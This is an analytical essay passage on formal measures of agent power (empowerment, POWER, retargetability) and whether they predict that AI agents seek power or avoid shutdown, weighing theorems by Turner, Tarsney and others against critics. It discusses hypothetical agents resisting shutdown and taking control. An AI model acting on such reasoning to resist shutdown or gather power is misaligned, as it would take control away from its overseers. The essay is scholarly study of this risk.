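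Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions of influence. For actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and observations $O_1, \dots, O_n$, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number, it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, given the earlier observations. In the umbrella example, every term is zero, because the rain already observed determines whether the agent carries an umbrella, and the umbrella reveals nothing about tomorrow's weather. The whole bit of mutual information flows from the observations to the actions. In general, the mutual information between the two sequences is the sum of the flows in the two directions. If the agent never reacts to what it observes, nothing flows from observations to actions,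 so the directed information from actions to observations equals the mutual information.

Capdepuy's thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), used this to extend empowerment to agents that react. It defines empowerment in the general case as the maximum directed information over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including those that depend on what it sees.

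Reacting doesn't always increase this maximum. Capdepuy cites a standard result that feedback can't raise the capacity of a channel without memory, one where earlier uses don't affect later ones. If the agent went back to the start of the noisy corridor after every attempt, it would have 0.53 bits per attempt whether or not it saw the earlier results. Feedback can help when one action changes what later actions can do, as it does in most worlds an agent might care about.

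The row of five lights has this kind of memory, because the agent can't do anything once it is trapped. If we record the whole path, an agent that can't see the lights has 1.97 bits. An agent that can see them can choose where to fall into the trap or which final room to enter, which makes seven distinguishable outcomes, or $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits.

### What a bit of observation is worth

Capdepuy also asked how much empowerment an agent gains from knowing something before it acts. One of the thesis's examples has the same structure as the signal room. The agent and the environment each supply a random bit, and the output shows whether the bits differ. The agent's empowerment is 0 bits if it doesn't know the environment's bit and 1 bit if it does.

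Some of the gain comes from knowing the extra fact when interpreting the result, and some comes from using it to choose a better action. The first part, which Capdepuy calls passive, requires no change in behaviour. Capdepuy proved that this part can't exceed the amount of information the agent has about the environment, but the thesis gives no upper limit for the total gain.

A larger version of the signal room shows how acting on information can add much more empowerment than recording it. Suppose a light shows which of two doors is safe. The other door leads to a trap, and behind the safe one the agent can choose among 1,024 rooms. An agent that can't see the light is trapped half the time, so its empowerment is half of $\log_2 1024$, or 5 bits. If we add the light to the recorded outcome but the agent still can't respond to it, its empowerment rises to 6 bits. If the agent can respond,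 it can choose any room or the trap, which gives just over 10 bits. The light carries 1 bit of information but adds about 5 bits of empowerment, of which only 1 comes from recording it.

Observation can be valuable even when the world is deterministic. In one of Capdepuy's experiments, an agent moves reliably around an 8-by-8 grid but can sense only whether a wall is next to it. Without any other information, its one-step empowerment is about 0.25 bits, because it usually can't tell how a move will change its next reading. If it knows its current reading and its last action, the average rises to about 0.69 bits. A memory with six states was enough to reach the same average.

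An agent can sometimes determine where it is without observing anything. Capdepuy describes a line of three cells with a wall at each end. An agent that is equally likely to be at either end has about 0.58 bits of one-step empowerment. If it moves left twice, it will be at the left end wherever it started, and it then has 1 bit. Fixed sequences can therefore reduce uncertainty as long as they lead from different starting points to the same place. They can't do this in the signal room, where the light has not yet been determined when the agent makes its plan.

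### Plasticity

The thesis made little use of the closed-loop definition. Nearly all of its other results concern single steps or agents without feedback. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) adopted the definition and extended directed information to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, so that one can measure an agent's influence partway through its life.

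Abel and colleagues also measured the flow of information in the opposite direction, from observations to actions, and called it plasticity. Open-loop agents have zero plasticity because their observations don't affect their actions. Every agent also has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its earlier actions determine its observations, so the observations add no information beyond those actions. This is the information-theoretic version of the point that a fixed plan loses nothing in a known deterministic world. They note that a definition of plasticity based on the agent's beliefs or memory could avoid this result, because an agent with limited memory may find such a world unpredictable.

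According to one of their propositions, the new definition reduces to Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment for open-loop agents. This is right for the version of empowerment that includes every observation. But the formula they give for Klyubin and colleagues' measure uses only the final observation, and the two versions give different results in the signal room. Directed information includes the light among the observations, so even an open-loop agent has 1 bit, whereas the end-state score is 0. A closed-loop formula may therefore give a higher number simply because it includes more observations.

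Abel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period, so the two can't both be as large as possible. Empowerment here means the influence that a particular agent actually exerts, not the most that any agent could exert. In the signal room, an agent that always goes to A has 1 bit of plasticity, because its action depends entirely on the light. But it has 0 bits of influence, since anyone who sees the light already knows what it will do and where it will end up. An agent that presses buttons at random has 0 bits of plasticity and 1 bit of influence.

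The agent that always reaches A is using its power to get what it wants, so it would be odd to call the random agent more powerful. The influence an agent happens to exert is a poor guide to how much power it has. To measure power with directed information, we have to take the maximum over everything the agent could do, as empowerment does.

### When open-loop scores are good enough

Gregor and colleagues concluded that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment". Researchers still use them, mainly because they are simpler. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses an open-loop version because it is "easy to audit and compare". *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses one for systems that move continuously. It approximates the effect of small changes in the actions by a linear channel with Gaussian noise. A standard method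 called water-filling finds the channel's capacity by dividing a limited amount of effort among the possible directions of control, with more going to those where the agent has a clearer effect.

There are many more plans that react to observations than fixed sequences of actions. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 32 fixed sequences of five actions. A plan that can respond to everything seen so far has to specify an action for 31 situations, so there are $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, such plans. Training agents to find good ones is also difficult. Gregor and colleagues' first method worked in small grids. With neural networks, it failed until they held the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned. The method also discouraged exploration, because the agent got a low reward for reaching a new state before it had learned to recognise which option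 led there.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, likewise describe directed information as "very difficult to optimize directly" in MDPs. But they also point to earlier work that makes the problem easier by breaking it into steps. If the agent can see the state $s$ and we record its whole path, its closed-loop empowerment with $n$ steps left is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)}\left( I(A;S' \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathfrak{E}_{n-1}(S')\right]\right)$$

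where $S'$ is the next state and $\mathfrak{E}_0 = 0$. One can work backwards from the last step without listing any plans. In the row of lights, the final choice is worth 1 bit, the last light brings the total to $\log_2 3$, and each earlier light adds one more distinguishable outcome. So the computational argument for open-loop scores is weaker than it looks, at least in small worlds that the agent can fully observe.

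Another defence of open-loop empowerment is that it is a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment over the same outcome, because an agent that can observe can also ignore what it sees. A high open-loop score is therefore good evidence that the agent has influence. The bound can fail if the two scores use different outcomes. With five lights, an agent that can't see has 1.97 bits of empowerment over its whole path, which is more than the 1.58 bits that a sighted agent has over the end states.

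A lower bound is not much help in comparing two states. The signal room's bound is 0 bits and the corridor's is 0.53 bits, but an agent that observes before it acts has more control in the signal room. Power-seeking arguments are largely about such comparisons, because they predict that agents will choose one state over another. They are also about capable agents, which can presumably observe before they act.

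Some agents do have to commit to their actions in advance. A space probe may be so far from Earth that it must carry out a manoeuvre before anyone there can react to how it is going. The open-loop figures are correct for an agent that can't respond to what it observes, and that agent should prefer the corridor to the signal room.

Many agents can observe some things but not others before they act, and missing even a few observations can lose them much of the benefit of seeing. With five lights and the same uniform rewards, the best average value is 0.75 for an agent that sees every light, 0.625 for one that sees four, and about 0.505 for one that sees none. Missing a single light therefore removes about half the benefit.

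## Whether agents choose the action that leaves more options

Power-seeking arguments predict what agents will do, but a measure of options only ranks states. The prediction requires a further inference that most agents will go to the state that scores higher. This inference can fail even when every measure ranks the states the same way.

### When gaining power is a detour

Turner and colleagues give an example in which a patient agent first goes either north or north-east. When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

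These figures come from the following layout. The north room is one where the agent can stay for good. The north-east hall is one the agent must leave at once for one of two final rooms. The agent can also walk from the north room to the hall, but not back.

| | North room | North-east hall |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states, including the current one | 4 | 3 |
| Empowerment over two or more steps | 2 bits | 1 bit |
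| POWER, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of reward functions that make it the best first move | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that wants to end up in one of the final rooms has no reason to visit the north room on the way. It goes north only if the north room has the highest reward of the three places where it could settle, which is true a third of the time.

The score and the choice differ because POWER averages value, while optimality probability counts how often a choice is best. When the north room is the best place to settle, an agent that goes there gains an average of 1/4 of a reward on every later step. When a final room is best, going north first delays the agent by one step and loses it 3/8 of a reward on average, but only once. The large gains outweigh the more frequent small losses in an average, but not in a count, which ignores their size. Turner and colleagues compare this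 to the difference between a mean and a median. Someone who had to choose a direction for the agent before learning its goal should choose north, even though an agent that already knows its goal should usually go north-east.

The majority for north-east depends entirely on that one lost step. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward loses nothing by passing through the north room. If it chose between equally good directions with equal probability, it would go north two-thirds of the time. A tiny penalty for delay can therefore reverse which action most goals favour, even though the POWER of both states stays the same.

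With orbits instead of the uniform distribution, the north room has at least as much POWER as the hall for most distributions in every orbit, but going north still doesn't tend to be optimal.

The conflict disappears when the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends to lead to more POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

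### Options that agents use up

Ofer, the critic who raised the action log, described a more extreme case, in which most optimal policies immediately leave the state with the most POWER. In a simple version, an agent starts in a room where it can stay or go through one of four one-way doors, each leading to a different room that it can never leave. With uniform rewards, the starting room has a POWER of 5/6, because the agent can settle in the best of five rooms. Each of the other rooms has a POWER of 1/2. But the agent stays only if the starting room is the best of the five, so it leaves on the first move under four-fifths of reward functions.

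Adding doors makes the mismatch worse. With 99 doors, the starting room's POWER rises to 0.99, while the share of reward functions under which the agent stays there falls to 1 per cent.

Turner accepted the example. The theorem about long-run outcomes handles it correctly, since four of the five places to settle are behind the doors. But an earlier version of the paper said that actions which allow strictly more control are "always robustly instrumental". Turner agreed that this sentence was poorly worded and changed it.

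This is a problem for every way of counting options. The starting room also has more reachable states and more empowerment than the others, and an agent that maximised empowerment would never leave it. Similarly, money is useful for many goals mostly because people can spend it. An agent with a fixed goal, in a world it fully understands, has no reason to keep options it knows it won't use. If it expects to learn something relevant later, as in the signal room, it has a reason to wait, but only until it has learned it.

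### Chess with random evaluations

There is some experimental evidence that choices based on random goals favour having more options. A chess program usually looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and works back from them, choosing the highest-scoring moves for itself and the lowest-scoring ones for its opponent. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but its play became much stronger as it looked further ahead, a result chess programmers call the Beal effect. Beal and Smith attributed it to mobility, because a player with many moves available is more likely to have a winning one among them.

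Suppose White has two moves. The first leaves Black with two replies and the second leaves Black with four, and each of the six resulting positions gets a random score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. Two times in three, the lowest of the six scores follows the second move, so White picks the first. Extra choices for White later in the game have the opposite effect, making White more likely to pick the move that leads to them. If Black has a single reply either way, and White can then choose among three positions after the first move but has only one after the second, White picks the first move three times in four.

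*The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) proves a general version of this. For simplicity, it assumes that after any given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. If one move gives White at least as many choices as another at every later turn, and gives Black at most as many, White is at least as likely to choose that move as the other, and strictly more likely if any of the numbers differ. But if every position in the game has the same number of moves, White is equally likely to choose any move. Ofer's action log removed differences in POWER in the same way.

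This theorem concerns which moves the program picks, not whether they are good. To explain the stronger play, Levene and Fenner also had to assume that mobility helps a player win, which is reasonable for chess and Othello but depends on the game. They also found that looking further ahead doesn't always make good moves more likely. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, tests of the effect must also account for checkmates, because a program that looks further ahead will find more of them regardless of how it scores other positions.

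The Beal effect supports the claim that options are useful, because random scores lead the program to moves that help it win at chess even though the scores don't represent winning. The effect is weaker evidence about agents with lasting goals. The program gets new random scores each time it searches, so it never pursues one position for long. An agent with one fixed random goal would eventually use up its options, as in Ofer's example.

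### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney avoids the detour by making utility depend only on the final outcome, so that delay costs nothing. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. Its power is the set of lotteries it can choose from. Tarsney represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random, from a distribution that meets three conditions:

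1. Exchanging the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
2. No region of possible utility functions has zero probability.
3. The agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally.

Power is weakly convergent if such an agent, choosing between two situations, is always at least as likely to pick the more powerful one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to pick the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means.

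| The more powerful situation's set of lotteries | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set and something more | Strict |
| Contains the other set entirely in its interior | Absolute |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set and something more | Weak |
| Contains a relabelled copy entirely in its interior | Strict |

Gallow objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney grants that the first two results are elementary but argues that they still have consequences. An agent that could gain power in the second sense would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The results also cover free information, which never takes away any of an agent's lotteries because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

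Most real choices don't fit any row of the table, because neither set contains the other or a copy of it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can fill the gap. With four possible outcomes, the proof compares these two situations:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- The agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

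An easy-to-please agent gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The first two rows below show the highest utility each agent can expect, and the other rows show the measures' scores for the same two situations.

| | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
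| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average best value, uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Highest probability of reaching an outcome, averaged over outcomes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Empowerment is higher when the agent can rule out an outcome, reachability is higher when it can boost one, and the average best value is the same for both. None of these three families of measure correctly predicts every agent's choice. Nearly all agents will choose to rule out an outcome if nearly all are easy to please, and to boost one if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions allow both populations. So any measure that assigns every situation a number will sometimes make the wrong prediction, unless it includes information about what agents want.

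Power is a better predictor of an agent's choice when the agent has a chance of getting nearly all of it. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better situation than that, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose the agent could give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. An agent that is hard to please could then expect 0.97. It would accept up to a 48 per cent risk of ending up with nothing for a chance at this power instead of the boost.

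An agent that is easy to please would be slightly worse off with near-absolute power, because it could expect 0.99 instead of the 1 it gets by ruling out the bad outcome. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

### Which goals are likely

Tarsney's first condition and Turner's orbits have the same weakness, because both treat every permutation of a goal equally. Turner and colleagues accept that this ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

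Turner later listed another limitation: the theorems ignore how people would express reward functions in practice. People tend to write rewards that depend on a few features, such as a robot's distance from its charger. If the rewards of individual states are shuffled, most of the resulting functions no longer depend on a few features, and people would be unlikely to write them.

Ofer's proposal to give simpler goals more weight could greatly change the majority. Suppose an agent has nine possible goals, each to be in a different state, and one of those states is being switched off. If we count permutations equally, eight of the nine goals favour staying on. But suppose describing the "off" goal takes 1 bit, describing each of the others takes 4 bits, and each bit halves a goal's probability. The "off" goal then has probability 1/2 and the other eight have 1/16 each, so only half the total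 weight favours staying on. If all nine descriptions were equally long, the share would return to eight in nine, so the result depends on the language in which we describe the goals.

Turner's co-author tried to repair the argument that simplicity would make little difference before withdrawing it. Even allowing for the extra bits, the co-author expected power-seeking to be at worst a little less probable than its opposite. A critic then pointed out that the repaired argument also needed a program that describes the whole environment and checks which permutations work, which would take far more than 100 bits. The argument's lower bound on the probability of the power-seeking goals was therefore less than $2^{-100}$ times the probability of the goals they came from, which is too small to be useful.

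The co-author still thought similar results would probably hold in practice. The critic had argued only that the proof sketch didn't rule out power-seeking goals being that improbable, not that they actually are. The question is still open, and the answer seems likely to depend on the environment and on how goals are described.

This objection applies directly to claims about most members of an orbit and to POWER with independent rewards. It applies to empowerment and reachable sets only when someone adds assumptions about goals in order to predict behaviour.

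### Agents that don't optimise

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents find the best policy. They consider any process that chooses an outcome and has a setting $\theta$, such as a utility function, that can affect the choice. Let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set $A$. The process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that

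$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(A \mid \phi\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\theta)$$

for every setting $\theta$. Each setting that favours $A$ then has its own partner that favours $B$, as in the proof for optimal policies, so at least as many settings in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ permutations work and never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$.

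The paper's simplest example is a game of Pac-Man that can end with death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that maximises utility dies under two of the six and gets a fruit under the other four. This agent counts as retargetable, and so does one that picks an ending at random, which dies a third of the time whatever the utilities are. A process that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no change of setting affects its choice.

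An agent that picks the ending with the lowest utility also dies under two of the six. Any rule that depends only on the utilities and treats the endings alike will choose each ending a third of the time on average. The result is therefore very general, but it doesn't depend on power being useful. An agent that minimizes its own utility has the same tendency to survive as one that maximizes it. Both tend to survive because two of the three endings are fruits and the other is death.

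The result also depends on what the setting assigns values to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose that only going down keeps the player alive. If the setting gives a reward to each first action, four-fifths of settings with a single best action favour something other than going down, and the player dies. If it gives a reward to each possible final screen, most settings favour survival, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over first actions less worrying than retargetability over final screens, but also less useful in practice.

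They then apply the idea to training. The process is now a learning algorithm, and its setting is a reward function that gives a fixed amount for each kind of item the player holds at the end. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to the rooms beyond. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it still trains the player to stay in the first room holding a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values will make it train the player to leave and get the sword.

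This partly answers the complaint about unrealistic permutations, because a designer might easily swap the values of a key and a sword. But the majority is much weaker, since the argument shows only that at least as many settings lead the player out of the room as keep it there. When every possible final screen can have its own reward, a perfect planner leaves the room under an overwhelming majority of settings.

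Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a good algorithm can learn many tasks. They name three situations in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying: the system's goals match human interests, its decisions aren't retargetable, or its decisions are retargetable only over actions.

A year later, in 2023, Turner judged the pixel-flipping result practically irrelevant to alignment, because a reward function isn't a goal and real policies aren't optimal. Turner also explained that reward usually works by adjusting a network during training, not by specifying the finished system's goal. These objections apply equally to POWER and optimality probability when people use them to predict what trained systems will do. They don't affect the mathematics, or the use of any of these measures to describe what an agent could do.

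Turner thought the retargetability paper treated reward more realistically. To link reward to behaviour outside training, the paper still needs the claim that different reward functions would give a system different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli call this claim speculation. Tarsney's results don't depend on where goals come from, but they assume that agents maximise expected utility.

### From useful to catastrophic

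Many agents could seek some power without seeking enough to endanger humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs the much stronger claim that many agents would probably pursue some instrumental goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the theorems don't establish that claim.

One reason is that the theorems suggest that agents avoid being shut down, but don't show that they would try to take control. Avoiding shutdown would matter if an agent were already trying to take control and somebody wanted to stop it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

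The theorems also define "power" broadly, as being in a good position to achieve one's goals. Thorstad points out that an agent could want such a position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. This objection applies to every measure of options, since none shows what the agent would do with its options or who would lose as a result.

Thorstad also objects to the use of permutations. Suppose someone can help an old lady cross the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. If we swap the two values, this person becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to have become a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values to actions at random. Thorstad expects the same of a superintelligent agent whose training was reasonable, if imperfect.

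This is a strong objection to reading permutation counts as probabilities, and it applies to Tarsney's symmetry condition as much as to orbits. It does not establish how reliably training produces good values. Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer is evidence that it could recognise the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence about what it would do when acting on its own.

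Tarsney shares some of Thorstad's caution and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A useful estimate of that chance would need evidence about how training shapes goals, which none of the measures includes.

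## What each measure implies about avoiding shutdown

If shutdown is a terminal state, every measure gives it a very low score. But agents don't always choose the higher-scoring state, as in the example of the room with one-way doors. To predict whether they avoid shutdown, we need to know what share of goals make staying on the best choice, which depends a lot on how we model the agent and its off state.

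### Corollary 6.14 and Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues base their claim about shutdown on Corollary 6.14, which concerns 1-cycles, or states where the agent can choose to stay. If an agent can be sure of settling in either of two 1-cycles, $x$ and another, then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than $x$ as to end up in $x$. If the agent can also settle in a third 1-cycle, then in at least one orbit, strictly more reward functions favor ending up somewhere other than $x$.

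The corollary follows from Theorem 6.13 but is much easier to apply. The smaller set of outcomes contains only "stay in $x$ forever", and the larger set contains every other long-run outcome. Swapping $x$ with the other 1-cycle puts a copy of the smaller set inside the larger one. The two sets together cover all long-run outcomes, so no third option can affect the comparison. The environment therefore doesn't need similar rooms or any other symmetry.

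An agent can leave an ordinary state after entering it, but it can't leave a terminal state. So if agents tend to end up somewhere other than a given terminal state, they must tend never to enter it. Turner and colleagues use this reasoning to infer shutdown avoidance from the corollary.

Their example is a position in Pac-Man where going left means running into a ghost. The player then enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the game. Going another way keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, none of which are available by going left. Average-optimal players therefore tend not to go left. This follows from the rules of movement and doesn't depend on the game's usual scoring.

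The corollary applies here because the "game over" state shows the final configuration. If every game ended in the same blank screen, there would be only one long-run outcome and the corollary wouldn't apply. Many of the thousands of other outcomes are presumably also "game over" screens, with the ghosts in different places, so the corollary shows that players tend to avoid this particular death, not that they tend to survive.

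### Delay, restarts and impatience

The corollary does not apply to delaying shutdown. A finite number of steps has no effect on a long-run average, so an agent that maximizes average reward has no reason to prefer a later shutdown if it will end up in the same off state whatever it does. An agent that discounts future reward may prefer an earlier or a later shutdown. Suppose it can turn off now or spend one step in a waiting room first. Waiting is better only if the waiting room has a higher reward than the off state, which is true for half of reward functions when rewards are independent and uniform.

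The corollary also doesn't cover shutdown that somebody will undo. If engineers switch a robot off every evening and restart it every morning, the off state isn't terminal. The robot can still reach every state it could have reached before, and one night off doesn't change its long-run average.

Agents that discount heavily also fall outside the corollary. Suppose an agent can either turn off or enter a hall that leads to two rooms where it can settle. If the hall has reward $h$ and the rooms have rewards $a$ and $b$, staying on is worth $(1-\gamma)h + \gamma\max(a,b)$ per step, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. With independent uniform rewards, this averages

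$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

This average is also the share of reward functions that favour staying on. The reward for being off is uniform between 0 and 1, so its chance of falling below any value in that range equals that value. The share is about 2/3 for a very patient agent and 0.58 when $\gamma = 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is 1/2, because the agent compares only the hall with the off state.

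The same reasoning applies to any choice between staying on and a single off state if the off state's reward is uniformly distributed and independent of the other rewards. The share of goals that favour staying on then equals the average best value of staying on. In this special case, an average over goals, which is what POWER measures, predicts how often agents avoid shutdown.

### Staying on with and without feedback

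Suppose a patient agent chooses between an off state and the signal room, where a light of random colour determines which of two buttons leads to room A and which to room B. Rewards are again independent and uniform.

If the agent sees the light before it presses a button, it can pick either room. The agent stays on unless the off state has the highest of the three rewards, so staying on is optimal for 2/3 of goals.

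If the agent must commit to a button in advance, it reaches room A half the time whichever button it chooses. Staying on is then worth the average of the two rooms' rewards, which beats the off state for exactly half of goals. The agent therefore has no tendency to avoid shutdown, even though the off state is terminal and staying on has two possible outcomes.

Permuting the rewards helps explain the figure of 1/2. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 to the off state and the two rooms. The committed agent turns off in four of them, those where being off is worth 1 or 0.8, because the rooms then average only 0.4 or 0.5 respectively. With rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, it turns off in only two of the six, because the rooms average 0.5 when being off is worth 0.2. The observing agent turns off in two of the six assignments for both sets of rewards.

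The table adds a third set of rewards and the noisy corridor, where the agent reaches the end it aims for nine times in ten.

| Alternative to being off | Share of goals that favour staying on | Off is best: 1, 0.95, 0 | Off is best: 1, 0.8, 0 | Off is best: 1, 0.2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal room, agent sees the light | 0.667 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signal room, agent commits in advance | 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
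| Noisy corridor | 0.633 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

For the committed agent, the result depends on whether the middle reward is above or below the midpoint of the other two. Subtracting every reward from 1 swaps these two kinds of orbit, so they are equally likely when rewards are drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

None of this contradicts Corollary 6.14, which requires a second state where the agent can be sure of settling. The observing agent has two such states besides the off state, but the committed agent has none, because its only alternative to turning off is an even chance of each room. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent's policy can respond to the full state, which here includes the colour of the light, and leave partly observable worlds to future work.

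The corridor doesn't meet the corollary's condition either. A clear majority of goals there still favour staying on, but in some orbits goals favour turning off by four to two. A failure rate of one in ten therefore weakens the overall tendency only slightly, but it makes a claim about every orbit false. The same is true for an agent that misreads the light one time in ten.

In this example, open-loop empowerment scores the signal room and the off state equally, at 0 bits, which gives the right prediction for the committed agent but the wrong one for the observing agent. Counting possible end states scores the signal room higher whether or not the agent can see the light, so its prediction is right only for the observing agent.

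### More than one way to be off

So far there has been a single off state. But a robot might be able to park in any of several places before it cuts its own power, and its goal might rank those places differently. Suppose it can reliably reach $m$ live outcomes and $k$ distinguishable off states, with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the share of goals that favour staying on is

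$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

With two live outcomes and one off state, 2/3 of goals favour staying on. With five off states, only 2/7 do, so most goals favour shutdown. The measures also switch to favouring shutdown. An agent that has decided to shut down can still choose among five off states, which gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment and an average best reward of 5/6, compared with 1 bit and 2/3 for an agent that has decided to stay on.

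Corollary 6.14 remains true in this case. Each of the five off states is best for only a seventh of goals, so agents tend not to end up in any particular one, but they still tend to end up in one of the five. Thorstad's Dreamland relies on the same distinction, with a much larger network of states.

The formula counts only off states that the agent can choose between. If the robot's power cuts out at a random one of the five places, shutting down is worth the average of five rewards, which is rarely very high. Staying on is then best for 11/15 of goals (about 73 per cent), compared with 2/3 when there is a single off state. The share is also 2/3 if the robot can choose the place but its goal never distinguishes between the five. Deciding which off states to count separately raises the same problem as the dispute over "game over" screens.

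The formula also counts against a stronger claim in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), that preventing shutdown is optimal for almost all reward functions. The paper calls the exceptions "measure-zero", meaning that a random draw would practically never produce one. With independent rewards, one off state and $m$ live outcomes, the exceptions make up $1/(m+1)$ of reward functions, which is a third when there are two live outcomes and still 1 per cent when there are 99. The exceptions would have measure zero if being off always had a reward of 0 and everything else had a positive reward, but that assumption would build the conclusion into the choice of goals.

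### Trained agents in a new situation

These shares come from drawing goals at random from everything a reward function could express, but training rules many of those goals out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the tendency to avoid shutdown remains when those goals are excluded. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. A goal is "training-compatible" if everything the trained agent does in its training situations is optimal under it.

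Many goals can pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit its training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent enters a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states, from which it can't return to familiar ones. The rewards of unfamiliar states had no effect during training, so a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible if those rewards are shuffled.

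The argument adapts Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability result:

1. Take a training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best, and a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to.
2. The off state pays its reward once, while the other state pays on every visit. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits, and suppose it is greater than 1.
3. Since shutting down is best, the off state's reward must be at least $V$ times the other state's reward.
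4. Swap the two rewards. Going to the other state is now worth at least $V$ times the larger reward, while shutting down is worth only the smaller one, so the agent stays on.

If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown is matched by $n$ goals that favour staying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour staying on. The agent's patience determines which states count towards $n$. For a room that the agent enters on its third move and never leaves, $V = \gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is greater than 1 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62.

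The bound resembles $m/(m+k)$ with one off state, but the two models treat being off differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving a terminal state's reward forever. If rewards are independent and uniform, and the only alternative is to stay in a room next door, turning off is optimal for half of goals. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives the off state's reward only once, so that reward must exceed the discounted total of all future rewards in the room. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it does so for only 0.5 per cent of goals.

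The amount of reward the final room gives relative to the off state can matter more than feedback. In the signal room, suppose the agent's final room gives the equivalent of 100 steps of reward and the off state gives reward once. Turning off is then best for about one goal in 30,000 if the agent sees the light and about one in 15,000 if it must commit in advance. Seeing the light still makes shutdown best for fewer goals, but staying on is best for almost all goals in both cases.

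Which model is better depends on the goal. A robot that wants a vase to stay intact still gets what it wants after it turns off, so it makes sense for the off state to keep giving reward. An off state that gives reward only once is more suitable for an agent that has to be running to collect anything.

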